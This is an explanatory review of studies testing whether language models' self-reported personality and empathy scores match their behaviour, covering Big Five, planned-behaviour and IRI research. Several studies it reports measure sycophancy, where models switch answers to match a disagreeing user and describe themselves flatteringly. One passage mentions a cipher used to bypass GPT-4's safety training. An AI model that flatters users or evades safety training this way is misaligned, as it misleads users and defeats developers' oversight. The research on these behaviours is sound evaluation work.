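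Unreliable ratings pull the correlation between self-report and behaviour towards zero. The correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

With reliabilities of .98 and .62, an observed correlation of .30 is corrected to .30/.78 = .38. The .78 is also the highest correlation one could expect to observe with these ratings, even if self-report matched behaviour perfectly. The correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor and barely changes a correlation near zero (.02 becomes .03).

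### Personalities set by a prompt

The strongest evidence that questionnaire scores match behaviour comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. They made 1,250 versions of each questionnaire by combining 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options.

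Larger, post-trained models gave the most consistent answers. For GPT-4o, scores on the 300-item questionnaire and the BFI-44 correlated at .90 on average. However, each model played 50 characters, so Gupta's objection to calculating reliability from one model's many personas also applies.

The researchers also compared the scores with 11 other questionnaires, for example on aggression. Since questionnaires might agree just because they share a format, they added a writing task for four of the models. Each prompt set one trait at one of nine levels, using adjectives and degree words like those in Okada's personas. Each model filled in the questionnaire and wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts, and a separate program estimated the Big Five traits from the posts.

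Questionnaire scores correlated with the program's estimates at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. The trait levels in the prompts also correlated strongly with the posts, averaging between .68 and .82 depending on the model. The weakest correlation was for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B (.47) and the strongest for agreeableness in GPT-4o (.89).

These results are about steered personalities rather than default ones. A model told to be extremely anxious will probably choose anxious answers and write anxious posts, so the match shows that it follows the instruction in both formats. An assistant without such an instruction may still behave differently from what its questionnaire answers suggest.

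The comparison with people also favours the models, because the prompts set each trait at levels from extremely low to extremely high, and a wider range raises a correlation. All else being equal, a spread 2.2 times as wide as people's would be enough to raise a correlation from .38 to .67.

In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can report on a questionnaire that it is "very agreeable, but behave aggressively" in real tasks with the same prompts.

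The match was much weaker in a study that used people's impressions. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots with various personality designs and compared their self-reports with users' perceptions of them. According to *Beyond Self-Reports*, the correlations were weak. These chatbots also had steered personalities, so steering alone doesn't guarantee a close match. A program's inferences from the words in a post may match a self-report more easily than the impressions of a person who has talked to the chatbot.

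### Big Five scores and choices in tasks

*The Personality Illusion* tests models without a steered personality. The researchers gave 12 post-trained models the BFI-44 and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, bad cards lose them, and turning over more cards is riskier.
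- In an association task, the model pairs words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups, which measures implicit bias.
- In a quiz, the model states its confidence in each answer and then states it again on review. This gives two measures of honesty: whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the two statements of confidence agree.
- In a set of moral dilemmas, the model answers once alone and once after reading that the user disagrees. Changing its answer to match the user counts as sycophancy.

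About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task measure were statistically significant. Chance alone would make about 5 percent significant at the usual threshold, so the scores may well have been related to behaviour in some way. But 52 percent of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people would predict, so a reader who interpreted the scores like a person's would have predicted the direction about as well as by guessing.

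Some of the largest models did better. Of all links, significant or not, 64 percent had the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

The researchers then told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply under all three (a standardised coefficient of about 4), but sycophancy hardly changed (coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32, with a main figure of 0.03). A similar prompt for self-regulation raised the models' self-reported scores for that trait but did not reliably change their risk-taking in the card game.

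Sycophancy is a debatable test of agreeableness, though. The two tend to go together in people, but a kind assistant has no obvious reason to change its mind about a moral dilemma. The result shows that the prompt did not make the models more compliant, but they may still have become warmer or more patient. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts can also affect capabilities and safety.

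### Whether the Big Five are too broad

A Big Five trait is meant to describe behaviour across many situations, so even in people it predicts any single act weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. A weak correlation between a model's agreeableness score and its behaviour on one task could therefore reflect a limitation of the Big Five rather than of the model's self-knowledge.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, tests this objection using the theory of planned behaviour. The theory holds that people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on this theory ask about one specific act. Where a Big Five item might ask whether the respondent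 is cautious, a planned-behaviour item asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47.

The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and the same four types of task. In one condition, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, so the model could see its answers while doing the task. In the other, they were in separate conversations. The table shows the average correlations between planned-behaviour answers and behaviour.

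| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | .22 | .12 |
| Avoiding implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the correlation for the first three tasks averaged .40, which is within the range for people. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on those tasks. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction. The objection is therefore right that specific questions can predict behaviour when broad traits do not.

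But most of the improvement disappeared when the models' answers were no longer in context. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive overall correlation across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the best performer in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from .72 to −.14.

The sycophancy result suggests this is because having the questionnaire in the conversation changed how the models behaved. Their self-reports were fairly consistent between the two conditions (.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−.02). The .47 therefore seems to have mostly measured the questionnaire's influence, so Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations when the aim is to predict how a model will behave in use.

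When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers in the implicit association task were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. However, someone who relied on the self-report would expect less stereotyping where there was more.

The researchers calculated these correlations within each model, across 54 conditions that varied the temperature, random seed, system prompt and version of the questionnaire. The correlations show whether a model's behaviour changes along with its self-description, not whether the more honest of two models describes itself as more honest.

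Giving the models 30 different characters to play usually made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but no model gained a reliable link between self-report and behaviour that it had lacked before. For honesty, the correlation across separate conversations fell from .53 to .38.

### Items written for models, and many replies

Researchers can also answer the objection by averaging over many acts. If a trait correlates with each act at r, and the acts correlate with one another at c, its correlation with the average of n acts is

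r√n/√(1 + (n − 1)c)

With r = .20 and c = .10, the expected correlation is .20 for a single act, .38 for five acts and .48 for twelve. In Contreras, people rated an average of twelve replies per model, so the study is less open to the complaint about single acts. Its items are about the behaviour of language models, so it also avoids the complaint that human traits don't suit programs.

| Scale | What a high scorer does | Self-report and people's ratings | People's and judge models' ratings | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people's ratings, corrected |
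|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, engages | .18 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | gives original, confident opinions | .10 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | .40 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
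| Average | | .09 | .51 | | |

People and the judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) agreed fairly well about how the 25 models behaved, so there were real differences for self-reports to match. On average, the self-reports hardly matched them (.09), and the 95 percent confidence interval of −.07 to .18 rules out even a moderate average link.

Self-description fails most clearly on guardedness, because this trait had the most reliable ratings and the closest agreement between people and judges. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

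Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71 percent of the highest value possible given how unreliable the ratings were, and it was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts. But the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). If the link is real, the self-reports seem to reflect how much unrequested material a model adds rather than the length of its replies.

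With 25 models, the results for single scales are imprecise. The interval for boldness, for example, runs from −.33 to .47, so a useful correlation is still possible. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. The 20 prompts may also have missed situations in which the models differ more. The correlations also do not show whether assistants as a group are as responsive as their self-descriptions indicate.

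Judge models can make self-reports look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only judge models would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked. The difference between the correlations was just significant (p = .04) in a single test, so the test needs repeating. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the difference. The judge models may associate the same traits with a good assistant as the tested models do.

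### Replies to everyday questions

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used 104 questions that people had asked in chatbot conversations and requests for advice, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. These ratings showed which replies appeal to people high in a given trait. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each reply, then ranked the Big Five traits for each model by that model's probabilities for the replies associated with them.

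The trait rankings from two Big Five questionnaires had an average correlation of .77 with each other, but the ranking from the replies correlated with them at only .26 and .11. The gap between .77 and the lower figures was significant. For individual models, the correlation between the replies and the longer questionnaire ranged from −.50 to .90, which is unsurprising with only five traits to rank. Conscientiousness never ranked higher in the replies than on the longer questionnaire, so these models may overstate it in particular.

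People's questionnaire scores did predict which of these replies they identified with, so the mismatch isn't simply because the replies measure something else. However, the method measures the probability a model assigns to someone else's reply, and the model might express a trait differently in its own words.

Models can easily recognise which trait an item measures, so Song and colleagues also rewrote the BFI-44 items to make the traits less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item measured explained 49 percent of the variation in a model's answers to the original items, but only 24 percent for the rewritten ones. Answers to the rewritten items also matched the replies somewhat better. Much of the consistency in a model's profile may therefore come from the model recognising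 each trait and answering all its items the same way.

### What post-training changes

Post-training seems to explain part of the gap between self-description and behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* compares six base models with their post-trained versions. The post-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, while conscientiousness and extraversion did not change significantly. Their answers also varied less, except on agreeableness.

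The size of these shifts is less clear. The paper describes post-trained models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, but this figure comes from a regression that predicts whether a model is post-trained. Its coefficient of 1.48 means that a model scoring one standard deviation higher in openness has about 4.4 times (e^1.48) the odds of being post-trained, with the other traits held constant. It doesn't measure the difference between the two groups' averages.

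Some of the shift may also come from base models answering partly at random. Serapio-García and colleagues found that base Llama 2 models' scores on two Big Five questionnaires were practically uncorrelated, while the average correlations for the post-trained versions ranged from .59 to .82.

Training can produce accurate self-descriptions, as it did in the models fine-tuned to take risks, but ordinary post-training seems to affect self-description and behaviour differently. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after post-training, using a questionnaire about values. Scores for prosocial values, such as concern for other people's welfare, rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probability of replies that express those values rose in seven and fell in five. Post-training shifted the values expressed in the replies in much the same way in all four models, but these shifts did not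 match those in the questionnaire scores.

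## Reading an empathy score

Empathy scores need all of these controls, but they are also harder to interpret. Agreeing with an empathy item makes a model look compassionate, but many items also involve claiming to feel something, which developers often train assistants not to do. A model can therefore score higher because the answers are flattering or lower because it avoids claiming feelings, regardless of how it replies to people.

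### The Interpersonal Reactivity Index

The most widely used empathy questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which the psychologist Mark Davis introduced in 1980. It has 28 items in four subscales of seven. Respondents rate how well each item describes them on a five-point scale, which some researchers number from 0 to 4 and others from 1 to 5. The human averages below use the 1-to-5 numbering and come from *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026). The items below are paraphrased.

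| Subscale | What it measures | Example | Human average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking | seeing things from other people's point of view | I picture myself in someone's position before I criticise them. | 3.58 (0.60) |
| Fantasy | imagining oneself into stories | After a film, I have felt like one of its characters. | 3.44 (0.76) |
| Empathic concern | sympathy for others | I often feel tenderness towards people who are worse off than I am. | 3.70 (0.61) |
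| Personal distress | one's own anxiety when others are upset | Tense, emotional scenes frighten me. | 2.72 (0.67) |

The four scores should stay separate. Someone who panics when a friend cries gets a high score for personal distress, but may be too upset to help. *Exploring Empathic Space* cites evidence that this subscale correlates negatively with other measures of empathy, and *What Do You Have in Mind?* mentions studies in which researchers question whether the fantasy subscale measures empathy. Suppose one person scores 4.5 for perspective taking, 3.0 for fantasy, 4.5 for concern and 1.5 for distress, while another scores 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Both totals are 13.5, although the first person is calm and considerate and the second is easily overwhelmed.

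*Empathy, Autistic Tendencies, and Systemizing Tendencies* therefore reports the four scales without a total. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) complain in *Investigation on the Rationality of the Extant Ways of Scoring* that psychologists often score the index in arbitrary, unverified ways.

### Items about conduct and items about feelings

The subscales also differ in how well researchers can check the answers. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a paper on robots that offer help unprompted, gives a slightly reworded version of the perspective-taking items. Some describe conduct, such as considering both sides of an argument before deciding or, in a reverse-keyed item, spending little time listening to others when sure of being right. A researcher can give an assistant a one-sided account of a quarrel and see whether its reply considers the other person. Other items describe private mental acts, such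 as imagining how things look to a friend, and one describes what the respondent does when angry.

Empathic concern is mostly about feelings, such as warmth towards less fortunate people or a lack of sympathy for people in difficulty. Fantasy and personal distress are also largely about inner experience. A transcript can show that an assistant wrote a tender reply, but not that it felt tenderness. A report on a model should therefore score items about conduct separately from items about feelings.

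Measurements of a model's internal activity don't yet provide a good check on the feeling items. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes that track internal activity associated with four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity). They ran the probes on eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters during conversations, and asked each model to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Even where the rating and the probe were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2 percent of the variation in the ratings. Asking the question changed the internal activity, and the ratings followed the state after the question more closely than the state before it.

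The ratings weren't specific either. The rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. These were momentary states rather than lasting tendencies, but the result gives little reason to think a model's 5 for tenderness measures tenderness.

### Scores that models have given themselves

Published empathy scores for models range from far above the human average to far below it. An early high result comes from PsychoBench, a collection of 13 psychological scales introduced in *Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). On its ten-item empathy scale, which is based on Davis's work, all five models tested scored above the average of 366 people from Guangdong and Macao.

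*Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe, 2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, with the full IRI and four other questionnaires. ChatGPT scored below people on most of them. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) used the 16-item Toronto Empathy Questionnaire and found even lower scores.

| Study | Model | Scale | Model's score | People's average |
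|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 | ten items, 1 to 7 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | ten items, 1 to 7 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Schaaff and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | IRI empathic concern, 0 to 28 | 11 | 19.0 (men), 21.7 (women) |
| Schaaff and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Toronto, 0 to 64 | 41 | 43.6 (men), 48.3 (women) |
| Williams and Rosman | GPT-4o | Toronto, 0 to 64 | 14 | about 44.5 |
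| Williams and Rosman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Toronto, 0 to 64 | 12.5 | about 44.5 |

GPT-3.5 scored 1.6 standard deviations above the human average on the first scale and 1.9 below the average man on empathic concern. The scales differ, but how the answers were collected probably matters more. The PsychoBench prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that could reply only with numbers, so it could not explain that it has no feelings. The prompt also listed all the statements together, and Salecha's experiment suggests that this makes answers more flattering. Schaaff and colleagues let ChatGPT answer in its own words, and three people then matched each reply to one of the answer options. A reply denying any feelings would probably have received the lowest score.

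GPT-4's score also fell from 6.8 to 4.6 when Huang, Wang and colleagues wrote their prompts in a simple cipher to bypass its safety training. They treat the lower score as closer to the model's real character. But GPT-4 may have interpreted the encoded items less accurately, which would move its answers towards the middle of the scale.

The scores in Williams and Rosman seem to result from a scoring problem. Half of the 16 Toronto items are reverse-keyed, so a model that denied every feeling by always answering "never" should get 8 × 4 = 32 points. GPT-4o got 14, and five other models got 0. To get 0 under the normal scoring, a model would have to say that it is always indifferent to other people. It is more likely that refusals counted as zero or that nobody reversed the reverse-keyed items. On a test of understanding emotions in described situations, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and psychology students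 scored 0.71.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that models seem better at understanding feelings than at sharing them. Self-reports are weak evidence for this, though it may be true of what models write. A test of understanding has right answers, but a low score for shared feeling may show only that the model did not claim to share feelings.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

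Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (May 2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, investigated what such scores have in common. They worked in three steps:

1. They gave 50 models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, mood, values and well-being. Each item went into a separate request.
2. They reduced each model's answers on a questionnaire to one number, giving most weight to the items that best reflected the main pattern of differences between models on that questionnaire.
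3. They applied principal component analysis to the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores. This method finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the next such combination that is unrelated to the first, and so on.

The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the second explained 12.0 percent. If the 45 questionnaires had been unrelated, the first component would have explained about 8 percent by chance. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had a correlation with the first component greater than .50 in absolute value.

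For the IRI, this correlation was .946, so the IRI score and the component share 89 percent of their variance (.946²). The correlations were similar for a questionnaire on mindfulness (.938) and one on difficulties in controlling emotions (.930). If someone already knows a model's score on the component, its IRI score adds very little information.

However, the IRI score here is a weighted mixture of all 28 items rather than one of the four usual subscale scores, and the pattern behind it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the answers. The direction of each questionnaire's score is also arbitrary, so the researchers report only the size of the correlation. The .946 therefore doesn't show whether models high on the component describe themselves as more or less empathetic.

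To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rate 300 items on six properties. These included inner-life content (how far an item concerns subjective experience) and social desirability (how good agreement makes the respondent look). For 289 of the items, the researchers could compare the ratings with the correlation between models' answers and the component.

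With the other properties held constant, the coefficient was .233 for inner-life content and −.406 for social desirability. Models that score high on the component thus tend to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with statements that make them look good. For example, they agree more that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset.

A comparison of prompts also supports the part about inner experience. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without an instruction to answer as a typical human. Without it, the variance between models was 13 times as large, both on an item about being compassionate and soft-hearted and on one about almost feeling another person's pain. The models gave largely similar answers for a typical person but differed on whether to say such things about themselves. Items about curiosity and persistence showed the same pattern,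 though, so it isn't confined to feelings.

Together, the six ratings explain only 22.1 percent of the variance in how strongly items correlate with the component. The other 78 percent comes from noise or from something the students did not rate. The 22.1 percent also describes differences between items, not between models, so it can't show how much of a gap between two models is due to claims about inner life.

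Some of the unexplained part may come from how the researchers coded the answers. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. One of them is "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". The questionnaire's standard answer scale runs from 1 for "very true" to 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that order, a negative correlation for these items means more agreement, and the link with inner-life content may be stronger than it looks.

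### Comparing the empathy of two models

Model A may score higher than model B on an empathy questionnaire because it is readier to claim experiences or gives more flattering answers, rather than because it is more empathetic. The IRI score overlaps so much with the component that a questionnaire on mindfulness or emotional control might distinguish the two models just as well. To make a claim specifically about empathy, a researcher would need to show that the models still differ after the component is removed.

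Even closely related models can score far apart on the component, which ran from −10.34 to 8.05 across the 50 models. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. The models in each pair probably differ less in how they treat upset users, though nobody seems to have compared them on this.

A follow-up paper, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, July 2026), suggests that the component combines two tendencies. The researchers gave 206 open models a 48-item questionnaire made up of existing items, paraphrases and new ones. One scale covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. The other covers distress, loss of control and admitted flaws. Among 67 models tested both before and after post-training, warmth rose in 62, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distress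 rose by only 0.04 on average, with large shifts in both directions.

Larger post-trained models claimed less distress (a correlation of −.42), but size and claimed distress were barely related among base models (.11). In an earlier test, the quarter of models that claimed the least distress had an average agreement with distress items of .19 when answering for themselves and .47 when answering for a simulated person. These models can describe distress but mostly don't attribute it to themselves.

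This is another reason to keep the IRI subscales separate. Empathic concern resembles the warmth scale and personal distress resembles the distress scale, so post-training may well raise concern scores while lowering distress scores or leaving them unchanged. An assistant that reports great concern and no distress may just be giving the self-description that developers reward.

The increase in warmth is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers had to restrict base models to the numbers on the scale, while post-trained models answered in the normal chat format. The raw scores also contained a good deal of direction bias (a correlation of about .6).

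Rewording the items to suit a program doesn't solve the problem. Paraphrased warmth items still measured the same thing if they described experience, but not if the researchers had replaced feeling with phrases such as "I process". A score on items about processing someone's sadness may therefore not be comparable with one on items about being moved by it.

### Empathy that people see in replies

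People who read models' replies often find them empathetic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' answers to real patients' questions with answers from doctors, nurses and other staff. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic than the staff. The other two studies were about dermatology.

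A combined estimate from the thirteen studies with suitable data put ChatGPT's replies 0.87 standard deviations above the professionals' (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the average ChatGPT reply would score higher than about 81 percent of the professionals' replies.

The comparison shows that the models, mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could write replies that seemed warmer than a clinician's, but it doesn't show which current assistant is the most empathetic. The raters were observers rather than the patients who had asked the questions, and 14 of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods, usually a single rating. Results varied greatly between studies, and the professionals may have been short of time.

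GPT-3.5's self-reported empathy was well above the human average in one study and well below it in another. Neither score would have helped anyone predict the result of the four GPT-3.5 studies in the combined estimate, where raters preferred the model's replies to the professionals' by 0.51 standard deviations.

The two measures can differ because they require different things of the model. To write a reply that people find empathetic, it has to recognise what the person is going through and respond to it. EPITOME, a scheme that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, counts three elements in a reply: expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the person's situation, and asking to hear more. A model can do most of this without making claims about its own feelings, but it has to make such claims to score high on empathic concern. If a developer trains a model to avoid these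 claims, its empathic concern score may fall while its replies stay as warm as before.

High ratings can also come from style. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* that the models they tested had distinct, predictable styles of punctuation, emojis and words. Some sympathetic sentences are also close to Barnum statements. For example, "That sounds really hard, and your feelings make sense" would suit nearly anyone who writes about a problem.

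A researcher could test whether a highly rated reply is generic by showing it to raters next to a different person's message. If the ratings stay high, the reply was generic, and if they fall, the model had responded to something particular in the original message.

### One score taken through the controls

Suppose a developer announces that its assistant scored 4.6 for empathic concern on the 1-to-5 scale and is therefore "more empathetic than its rivals". The score is (4.6 − 3.70)/0.61 = 1.5 standard deviations above the human average of 3.70, which would put a person above about 93 percent of others. All the results in this table are invented.

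| Control | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition and rewording | The average over ten wordings is 4.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between wordings. | The score is not an accident of the prompt, but differences of about 0.2 mean little. |
| Direction bias | The four forward-keyed items average 4.75 and the three reverse-keyed items average 1.6 before reversal. The corrected score is 4.58. | Direction bias explains almost none of the score. |
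| Flattery | In 20 pairs of equally flattering statements, the assistant chooses the one about concern 11 times. | Flattery could explain the high score, though an assistant with many good qualities might choose the same way. |
| Claims about feelings | The assistant scores 1.3 for personal distress. | It claims warm feelings but not distress, as post-training tends to encourage. The score is no evidence that it feels anything. |
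| Generic profile | Thirty other assistants average 4.5. | The difference of 0.1 is too small to support "more empathetic than its rivals". |
| False profile | The assistant rates its own profile 4.4, a rival's 4.3 and the reversed one 1.8. It picks out its own in 11 of 40 choices among four. | It rejects an unkind description but can't tell its own from a rival's. |
| Behaviour | Raters find 86 of its 100 replies to distressed users considerate, against a pass mark of 80. The other assistants average 85. | Its replies are considerate, and about as considerate as its rivals' replies. |

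The flattery result counts against the claim that empathy is this assistant's special strength. The assistant may still be empathetic, because an assistant equally strong in concern, diligence and calm would also choose concern about half the time.

The assistant's lead of 86 to 85 in the last row could easily be chance, because with 100 replies the standard error of its own rate is √(0.86 × 0.14/100), or 3.5 percentage points. In a further check, the raters see the same 100 replies next to other users' messages and find only 31 of them considerate. The assistant's replies were therefore mostly specific to the people it was answering, which we could not have learned from its score of 4.6.
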